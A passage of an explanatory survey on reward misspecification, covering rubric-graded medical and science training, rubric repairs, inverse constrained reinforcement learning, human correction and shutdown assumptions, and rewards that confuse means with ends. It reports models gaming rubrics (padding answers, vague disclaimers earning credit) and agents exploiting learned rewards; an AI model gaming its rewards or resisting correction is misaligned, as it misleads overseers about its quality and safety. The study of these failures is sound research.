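Answer A scores $(5 + 3 + 0 + 5)/15 \approx 0.87$, and answer B scores 1. But answer B recommends replacing ibuprofen with aspirin, which would also raise her risk of bleeding. It loses no marks for this because the rubric doesn't mention aspirin. If we add a criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending another drug that raises the risk, answer A scores 0.90 and answer B scores 0.75.

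A fault missing from the rubric has a weight of zero, as in the earlier weighted sums. Training usually compares several answers to the same prompt, so it would teach the model to recommend aspirin if answers that did so tended to meet more of the listed criteria.

### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

A bad answer can score well because the judge misapplies a criterion or because no criterion covers the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiments to separate these causes. They looked for judge errors by keeping the rubric fixed and comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They then compared the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric to find gaps in it.

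Their main policy model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On sample answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

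Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Rejected credits grew in the same way when the researchers trained larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical data. HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On this benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The paper reports this loss as 25 percent of the gain,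 but the scores it lists give 19 percent. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

However, the panel may not be more accurate than the strong judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with human experts, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) and each panel model scored about 80 out of 100, while the weak judge scored about 75. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct, although this is less likely because all three models had to reject a credit.

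### How judges give credit for missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35 percent, the judge treated something unstated as stated. In the other 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

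Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the same weakness on 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion. They had another model remove everything that met the criterion, leaving only generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit to a response that says only that guidelines differ between regions.

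A harm can be included in the scoring criteria and still have little effect on training. If the judge accepts a vague warning in place of a specific one, giving the criterion more weight also increases the reward for vague warnings.

Developers can sometimes detect this problem without an expensive panel. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy model the rubric, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the model learns to give such answers without seeing the rubric. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and in the weak-judge runs the gap stopped shrinking roughly when that score peaked. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it and the panel's score both depend on the rubric, so neither can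 reveal a missing criterion.

### When the rubric is applied well but leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the base model, the same model before this training. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

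The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science, about a fifth as much. Even in science, the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6 percent of its rubric-free comparisons with the base model.

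The "rubric-free" judges did have some written guidance. They had a list of the five qualities in the table and instructions to score an answer with many items and several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible for medical answers, but it may have strengthened the preference for the base model's shorter answers.

### What to include and what to avoid

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, held 90.2 percent of the weight. Those that penalise faults held 8.6 percent, and the rest fitted neither group. (All the weights in the training data were positive. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" rewards avoiding a fault, which has the same effect as a negative weight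 on the fault.)

During training, the point-weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. For criteria that penalise faults, the share fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met. The model seems to have made more errors partly because its answers contained more claims.

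Scores changed most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The answers went from meeting 25.6 percent of these criteria to meeting 60.4 percent, yet the rubric-free safety rating fell slightly. A developer who looked only at the rubric scores might have concluded that the model had become much safer.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it is easier to list what an answer should include than what it should avoid. A rubric's author can write down the facts that a good answer needs, but can't foresee every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier theory of attributes left out of a proxy. But one broad criterion can cover many faults. "Contains no medically incorrect statements" would apply to the aspirin advice even if the rubric's author never thought of aspirin. The judge would have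 to recognise the error without help from the rubric, so broad criteria need a more knowledgeable judge.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers didn't train a second model on a more balanced rubric, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the decline. They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria that penalise faults hold 22.5 percent of the weight. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 there, and they describe the weaker effects as consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But they tested the same model without training it on HealthBench's rubrics, so the balance of those rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less. The different prompts are a likelier reason. All the main quality ratings also come from language models, which may miss the same problems, and each configuration was trained only once.

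These experiments mostly measure faults in quality and only partly measure harms. A padded answer wastes the reader's time but rarely injures anyone. A false medical claim can lead to injury, but the correctness rating counts errors, not their consequences. The safety rating comes closest to measuring harm, and it fell by only 0.15 in the medical run and rose by 0.03 on HealthBench. But in direct comparisons by GPT-5.4, all four trained models lost to the base model on safety more often than they won. The experiments give good evidence that training on a rubric can worsen qualities the rubric barely rewards, but much weaker evidence about serious harms such as injury or loss of privacy.

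### Repairs that keep the same list

Researchers have proposed several repairs, which differ in whether they can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

| Repair | What it changes | Can it penalise a missing fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | Which listed criteria count at each step | No |
| Equal weight for each dimension | How much each listed criterion counts | No |
| Adaptive rubric with evidence checks | Wording, weights and strictness, plus some general checks | Only unsupported claims and poor focus |
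| Recovering absent dimensions | Adds part of an overall preference score | Yes, if the preference model penalises it |
| Online elicitation | Updates the rubric by comparing answers during training | Yes, if the comparisons reveal it |
| Adversarial repair | Searches for bad answers that pass, then edits the rubric | Yes, if the search finds it |

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step and score all the answers to a prompt on the ones that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ is above the average for its group, and let $f$ be the chance of dropping each criterion. Before rescaling, the answer's lead over its group has

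$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k \quad \text{and variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2.$$

Suppose half the criteria drop out on average. A 4-point lead from one criterion then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while the same lead spread evenly over four criteria has the same mean but a variance of 1. The reward for the one-criterion trick is noisier, so the model may learn it more slowly. The researchers offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of why it works.

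Removing criteria from a list can't make up for one that is missing. In the blood-thinner example, answer B does at least as well as answer A on every listed criterion, so it also does at least as well on any subset of them.

Dropping some of the criteria during training reduces the damage from long training. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test the results on separate benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science prompts, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining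 criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

The medical gain could be due to chance. Two medical runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same dropout settings had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, a bigger difference than the larger model's 2-point gain. The advantage of a variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together could also be due to chance. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but in the one setting with a second pair of runs, ordinary dropout did better in that pair.

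A rubric with many criteria of one kind can also lead a model to neglect criteria of other kinds. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat responses into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total reward rose, the score for communication style stagnated, and the score for conciseness criteria fell. To correct this, they take each answer's score on each dimension, subtract the group's average for that dimension, and divide by the standard deviation. They then give every dimension equal weight.

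This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's chat benchmark score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better version of dropout. On HealthBench the two methods scored about the same. Averaging the dimensions without the adjustment lowered the chat score to 64.8, because dimensions with widely varying scores dominated. Equal weighting can protect safety if a rubric has only a few safety criteria. But it removes any extra weight the rubric's writers gave to safety as a whole, and it does nothing for a dimension that has no criteria.

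### An adaptive rubric with checks for evidence

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, while keeping essential requirements above optional ones. It also rewrites vague criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite must preserve the original requirement and make the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate examples. These revisions can therefore clarify a criterion but can't add one on a new subject.

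The reward also includes some general checks. A criterion earns the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the response meets it, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence. The whole rubric reward is then

$$R = \min(\text{rubric score},\, U) \times \frac{1 + Q}{2},$$

where $U$ rates how well the evidence supports all the response's claims, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If the judge noticed that the aspirin advice was unsupported and gave answer B a $U$ of 0.6 and a $Q$ of 0.8, the reward would fall from 1 to 0.54. The checks can catch a false claim on any subject, but not a harmful response made up of true and relevant statements, such as one that reveals someone's address.

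Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, by 6 to 20 points across three models. Other training algorithms achieved much of this gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary training reached 70.0 percent, the DAPO algorithm reached 76.6 and MetaRubric reached 76.8. Removing the evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, which suggests the checks help modestly. Each result comes from one training run.

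When Fan and Yoon retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with only the final version of the rubric, it scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric. They suggest that the changes to the rubric worked because they matched the errors the model was making at each stage.

### Recovering what people notice but the rubric omits

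Xia and colleagues also propose a way to reward qualities that no criterion mentions. They use a reward model trained on people's overall preferences between responses, which may penalise faults that a rubric's authors forgot. They estimate how much of the preference score the rubric's dimensions can predict, and use only the remainder:

$$u = \frac{v - \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top \mathbf{d}}{\tau}$$

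Here $v$ is the preference score, $\mathbf{d}$ contains the rubric's dimension scores, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains the weights that best predict $v$ from $\mathbf{d}$, and $\tau$ rescales the remainder to a standard spread. This remainder becomes an extra dimension in the reward. If the preference model gives low scores to answers that recommend aspirin to someone on a blood thinner, the extra dimension can penalise answer B even though the rubric can't.

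Late in training, the model trained on the rubric alone scored 67.4 on the chat benchmark. Training on the preference model alone gave 77.1, adding the two rewards gave 78.1, and the new method gave 79.6, so most of the new method's improvement over the rubric came from using the preference model. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because they had no ready-made preference models for science and medicine.

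The remainder may reflect a value missing from the rubric, but it also contains the preference model's mistakes, such as any bias towards a style that the rubric doesn't reward. Rescaling can magnify these mistakes. If the rubric's dimensions explain 99 percent of the variation in the preference score, the method multiplies the remainder by ten and gives it the same weight as any other dimension. The method also doesn't identify what the rubric left out, so people can't easily check whether the new dimension measures a real harm.

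### Adding criteria before and during training

The simplest way to add missing criteria is to write them after someone notices a fault. In a method called RIFL, developers append a fixed set of negative criteria for tricks that models are known to use, which doesn't cover new ones.

Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues proposed in 2025, updates the rubric during training by comparing pairs of responses. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. Comparing answers A and B could reveal the need for a criterion about aspirin, but this would be less likely if both answers recommended it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this approach as a next step for the gaps they found, but didn't test it.

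In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a response that passes every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the response gets full marks and a second judge confirms the fault, another model edits the rubric so that the response loses points. A reviewer checks that the edit hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted edit. In their simplest example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The first model writes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the editing model adds a check for that error.

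The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt gave the better response a higher score in 70.1 percent of pairs, with ties counted as half. The repaired rubrics did so in 77.1 percent, and the best competing method in 74.0 percent. On the set of safety questions, the repairs raised accuracy from 89.9 to 91.6 percent. Average accuracy was lower, at 71.7 percent, when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing actual bad responses.

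The repaired rubrics also improved training, giving the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small policy models and five measures. They did especially well on measures that adjust for length and style, which is indirect evidence that they reduce reward hacking. The researchers didn't measure how much reward and quality diverged during training.

Adversarial repair can add a missing criterion, but it may more often make an existing one more precise. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. The method also depends on the information its models have learned. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and edited the rubrics. If that model hasn't learned that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, it is unlikely to write answer B as an attack or detect its fault, and answer B will still get full marks under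 the rubric.

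## Learning the missing penalties from people

Human couriers generally don't read customers' private messages, even if no written rule forbids it. The robot's designers can therefore learn a penalty they forgot from a record of couriers' deliveries. People can also watch the robot at work and change its reward when it does something wrong, much as developers can update a rubric during training.

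### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers constraints from expert demonstrations. If some behaviour would have earned more reward but no expert chose it, the method infers a constraint that explains why. In an example from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a lion attacks anyone who crosses the lower of two bridges, but the reward doesn't account for the lion. An agent that sees an expert take a longer route can conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge "for some unknown reason".

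Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that experts tend to choose high-reward behaviour, but not always. If $C$ is the set of forbidden things, the probability that an expert follows a course of action $\xi$ that $C$ allows is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every course of action that $C$ allows. Forbidding an option makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which makes all the remaining options more probable. The algorithm therefore looks for the constraint that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

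Suppose human couriers have the delivery robot's four options and always take the careful route. The known reward counts only benefit, so the options score 6, 10, 9 and 8. The table shows how often the model predicts couriers will choose each option.

| Forbidden so far | Careful | Crowd | Fence | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| Injury | 3.5% | 0% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
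| Injury, property damage | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Injury, property damage, reading messages | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With nothing forbidden, the model very poorly fits couriers who always take the careful route. The algorithm forbids injury first, because that removes the most probability from routes the couriers never take, then property damage, then reading messages. It learns the privacy constraint even though the designers never thought of privacy. However, it can forbid only states, actions and features that its model of the world represents, so it can't learn this constraint if the model has no variable for whether someone opened a message.

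The algorithm also needs a stopping rule. If it could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would always fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shrinks as the model's predictions get closer to the demonstrated behaviour. In their main tests, each new constraint had to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1.

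The first test of the algorithm used 100 simulated journeys across a 9-by-9 grid. The constraints it found matched real ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were heading for the bottom-right corner, so they would rarely have moved that way even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three patches of clear floor as forbidden. A lower threshold would have identified more of the obstacle, but might also have added more false constraints.

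The algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If one courier in a thousand reads a message, the algorithm can't learn to forbid reading messages, so someone has to remove the demonstrations that break the constraint first.

### Harmful, costly or unfamiliar

Suppose there is an alley that would save time, but no courier ever uses it.

| Why the couriers avoid the alley | What the robot should do |
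|---|---|
| Children play there | Avoid it |
| Its steps are tiring for people but not for the robot | Use it |
| They don't know it exists | Use it |

The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, and so is the constraint that the algorithm infers. This is the identification problem, in which the same behaviour can have several explanations that call for different actions in new situations. Recording more deliveries by the same couriers wouldn't help. Someone would have to ask the couriers, or observe them when the children are at school, to find out which explanation is right.

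When the couriers don't know the alley, the robot loses a useful shortcut. The opposite mistake, missing a real constraint, is more dangerous. Suppose reading messages is so slow that its benefit is only 3, compared with 6 for the careful route. Once the algorithm has forbidden injury and property damage, it already predicts that couriers will take the careful route 95 percent of the time. Forbidding message-reading would reduce the divergence by only about 0.05, so the algorithm stops without adding that constraint. If the robot later learns to read messages over the wireless network, which raises the benefit to 8, nothing it learned from the couriers will stop it.

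*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar rule for experts who earn the highest reward their constraints allow. It doesn't infer a constraint from behaviour that would earn no more than the expert's, because no constraint is needed to explain why the expert didn't choose it. Human demonstrations are therefore least informative about harms that would increase only a machine's reward, such as reading ten thousand people's messages in a second, which no human courier could do.

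The problem gets worse if the reward is also unknown. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Even when the constraints are known, they can hide the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for a method that could otherwise identify an expert's reward, apart from changes that don't affect the best policy. The method can't do so if a limit is holding the expert back. For example, if couriers drive at exactly the speed limit, their driving doesn't show how much faster they would like to go.

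*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that uses expert demonstrations to learn a limit on a total cost instead of an outright ban. But experts make mistakes, and the paper predicts that if the demonstrations aren't optimal, the method would learn a constraint that makes them look optimal.

Demonstrations of several tasks can reduce the ambiguity. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that trains a policy to do as well as the expert, then trains a classifier to tell the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. The classifier becomes the new constraint, and the process repeats. The method can use several tasks with different rewards. For example, a courier might gain nothing by reading messages during deliveries but a lot by reading them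 while chasing unpaid bills, so not reading them in either job is better evidence of a constraint than not reading them during deliveries alone.

### Demonstrators with different goals

Observing people with different goals can also help to separate personal dislikes from shared rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two types of traveller on a small grid. One prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. Their algorithm received ten journeys by each type, mixed together and unlabelled. It repeatedly estimates which type made each journey and what each type likes, then forbids cells if that makes the whole set of journeys more probable. If a rock-lover crosses a rocky cell, the algorithm can't treat the grass-lovers' avoidance of that cell as a rule.

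On a 5-by-5 grid, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a 2021 maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each cell is marked as either forbidden or allowed, these errors amount to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25.

Modelling two types of traveller probably explains little of this improvement. In a separate test over 50 sets of journeys, the same algorithm had an error of 0.023 when it modelled two types and 0.027 when it modelled one, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets. It may matter more that the new method learns the travellers' reward, which the 2021 method takes as given.

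The algorithm also wrongly forbade some cells that neither type had visited. These errors became slightly more common as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells while the number of journeys stayed at 20. The algorithm learns only absolute bans, and users have to tell it how many types of traveller there are.

### Treating unfamiliar states as suspicious

Some methods learn from safe demonstrations without trying to identify the constraints. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ came from safe human demonstrations. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of taking each action in each state.

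In states that look like the demonstrations, the agent receives the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives $\log \phi(s)$ instead, which is about −0.7 when $\phi(s)$ is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. When the classifier is unsure, the algorithm mixes the two rewards. The algorithm also lowers the Q-value of an unfamiliar state if it is higher than the value of a matching state in the demonstrations. This discourages the agent from risking unfamiliar states that appear to offer a high reward. An agent that does stray can still improve its score by returning to familiar states.

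The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators had a safety cost of zero in every task. The table compares the new method with an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety.

| Task | Cost, ordinary algorithm | Cost, new method | Reward, new method | Reward, human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
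| Circling | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The new method cut the safety cost by 30 to about 92 percent, but the cost always stayed well above the demonstrators' zero. The method also earned less reward than the demonstrators in three of the four tasks. In the circling task, another method that infers constraints explicitly had a safety cost of 5.5 with nearly the same reward. Results for the button task varied widely across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 73.

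This approach can penalise an omitted harm without anyone having to name it. If couriers never open private messages, a robot that opens one enters an unfamiliar state and loses reward. But the robot also loses reward for harmless new behaviour, and the classifier can detect that the robot has read a message only if the robot's description of its state includes that information.

### Correcting the reward while the robot works

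Demonstrations can't cover every situation, so people may also need to correct the robot as it acts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of limited resources to include such corrections. At regular intervals, the human looks at everything that has happened so far and then keeps the robot's proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off.

This isn't enough without further assumptions. They state in Proposition 3 that the best strategy for the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains and loses nothing. However soon the human checks, the robot could already have raised a mentioned attribute slightly while lowering an unmentioned one enormously. The model doesn't rule this out, because the robot's proxy score would have gone up.

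Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient. It never moves to a state if another state it could reach has at least as high a proxy score, changes no attribute more, and changes at least one attribute less. An efficient recommendation system may reduce the diversity of its content to make room for more advertising, but it won't do so if it gains nothing. Real systems may not meet this condition, especially early in training, when they often act at random.

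With an efficient robot, the human can guarantee some improvement by choosing the right attributes for the proxy. Theorem 3 tells them to choose those with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent. The proxy then equals true utility with every unmentioned attribute fixed at its current value. For small changes,

$$\Delta U \approx \sum_i (\text{sensitivity of attribute } i) \times \Delta C_i,$$

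where $\Delta C_i$ is the change in the resources that attribute $i$ uses. An efficient robot moves resources only from unmentioned attributes to mentioned ones. If every mentioned attribute has a higher sensitivity than every unmentioned one, each unit of resources it moves does more good than harm. The guarantee holds only near the current state, because sensitivities change as the robot moves.

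Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe these as the attributes that people "care most about" at the moment, but sensitivity also depends on resources. If reading a thousand private messages saves the delivery robot only a minute, privacy has very high sensitivity and belongs in the proxy, even if customers rarely think about it.

The human can repeat this process, updating the proxy as sensitivities change. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attributes tie and the proxy can include all but one of them. Suppose the recommendation system reaches a state where revenue, engagement and diversity are all 4 and well-being is 7.2. True utility is 19.2, compared with a maximum of 20, so moving resources from well-being to the other three would help. But a proxy that can include only two attributes must leave out one of those three, and the system might take resources from that one instead.

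### How fast the robot may change things

Proposition 4 adds a speed limit. If the robot moves slower than $\varepsilon$ and the human checks every $\delta$ units of time, the robot travels less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks. True utility is sure to improve if everything within that distance lies in the region where Theorem 3 holds.

The recommendation example shows how the limit can tighten. Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement together and lowers diversity and well-being equally. Starting from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, it can travel 12 units before true utility falls back to its starting value. At 1 unit a day, a weekly check would be enough. Once revenue and engagement reach 4.5, the system can overshoot the best state and end up worse off after only 1.9 units, which takes less than two days. On other paths the safe distance can be shorter. People therefore need to check more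 often, or slow the system down, as it approaches the best state, even though its earlier progress may have encouraged them to relax.

The proxy can contain only a few attributes, but the human has to keep track of all the attributes, including those left out. To know that revenue and engagement are the right ones to include, someone must compare their sensitivities with those of diversity and well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, yet the guarantee requires a human to judge how much it matters at every check. People will add privacy to the delivery robot's reward only if they notice that it is reading messages. They also have to notice the harm in time, and a leaked address might cause no obvious trouble until months later, after many checks.

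The human must also remain able to act on what they see. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the robot must not hinder people in changing its proxy. Their proofs assume that it always accepts a new proxy or an instruction to switch off.

### When feedback confuses means with ends

A reward learned from people's judgments can penalise harms that no designer listed, but it may not remove the need for this monitoring. Raters often judge where events are heading as well as what has happened so far, and a learning algorithm can easily fail to separate the two.

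In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them only for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

In their model, $r(s)$ is the true reward for being in state $s$, and $V_*(s)$ is the value of the state, which also counts the rewards expected to follow under the best policy. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two to a degree $\beta$, between 0 and 1, if it ranks policies in the same way as

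$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

They study an environment with three states. The agent usually starts in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ but sends it straight back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving through this cycle, and the worst is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which gives an average reward of −1.

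Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 1 percent. The table shows the average proxy reward for each behaviour, with the value of the common state set to zero.

| Degree of conflation $\beta$ | Proxy reward for the full cycle | Proxy reward for staying in the intermediate state | True average reward of the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | −1 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 2% | 10.0 | 18.6 | −1 |
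| 10% | 10.7 | 97.0 | −1 |

The intermediate state has a very high value because the goal is one step away. Even a small share of that value makes the proxy reward there positive, and the agent can collect this reward at every step, whereas it reaches the goal only about once in a hundred steps. Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the degree of conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent will choose the worst policy when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their proof uses $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which are sufficient but not necessary conditions, as the 2 percent row shows.

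They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. They assume that people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and prefer the one that leads to a more valuable state, with some random error. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that people consider only immediate rewards. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant (Theorem 2). In the three-state environment, an agent that maximises this reward again gets an average of −1, provided that

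$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, $M$ needs to be only slightly above 1 (Theorem 3). More data would not help, because the error comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 Atari experiment that produced similar behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, apparently because the reward model gave points for being close to success.

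The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state environment and assume that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a promising but unrewarding state. They also say their exact definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings. They cite 2024 work by Knox and others on a different misreading of feedback that can be harmless in theory. In that work, people judge how good an action is compared with the best one available. Treating those judgments as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged if the judgments are exact, but agents trained on approximate versions did poorly.

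The word "severe" could also mislead. An average of −1 is the worst possible in this environment, but only slightly worse than the 0 the agent would get by doing nothing. Most of the loss comes from never reaching the goal. In a real setting, the damage would depend on how harmful the intermediate state is.

The change of sign is the most worrying part of the example for harm penalties. The intermediate state has a true cost, which people accept because of what comes next, and the learned reward turns that cost into a bonus. Suppose raters prefer treatment plans that include surgery because surgery leads to recovery. A reward model could learn to reward the surgery itself, with no penalty for the pain and risk. The raters took those harms into account, but their choices didn't show that the harms were worth accepting only for the sake of recovery.

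## Guarding against harms that nobody listed

People can correct a reward function only after they notice a harm. Several remedies instead make the agent cautious in general, so nobody has to name the harm first.

### Holding everything else still

In their model of limited resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that can change only the attributes its proxy mentions. The proxy is again true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their starting values,

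$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)}),$$

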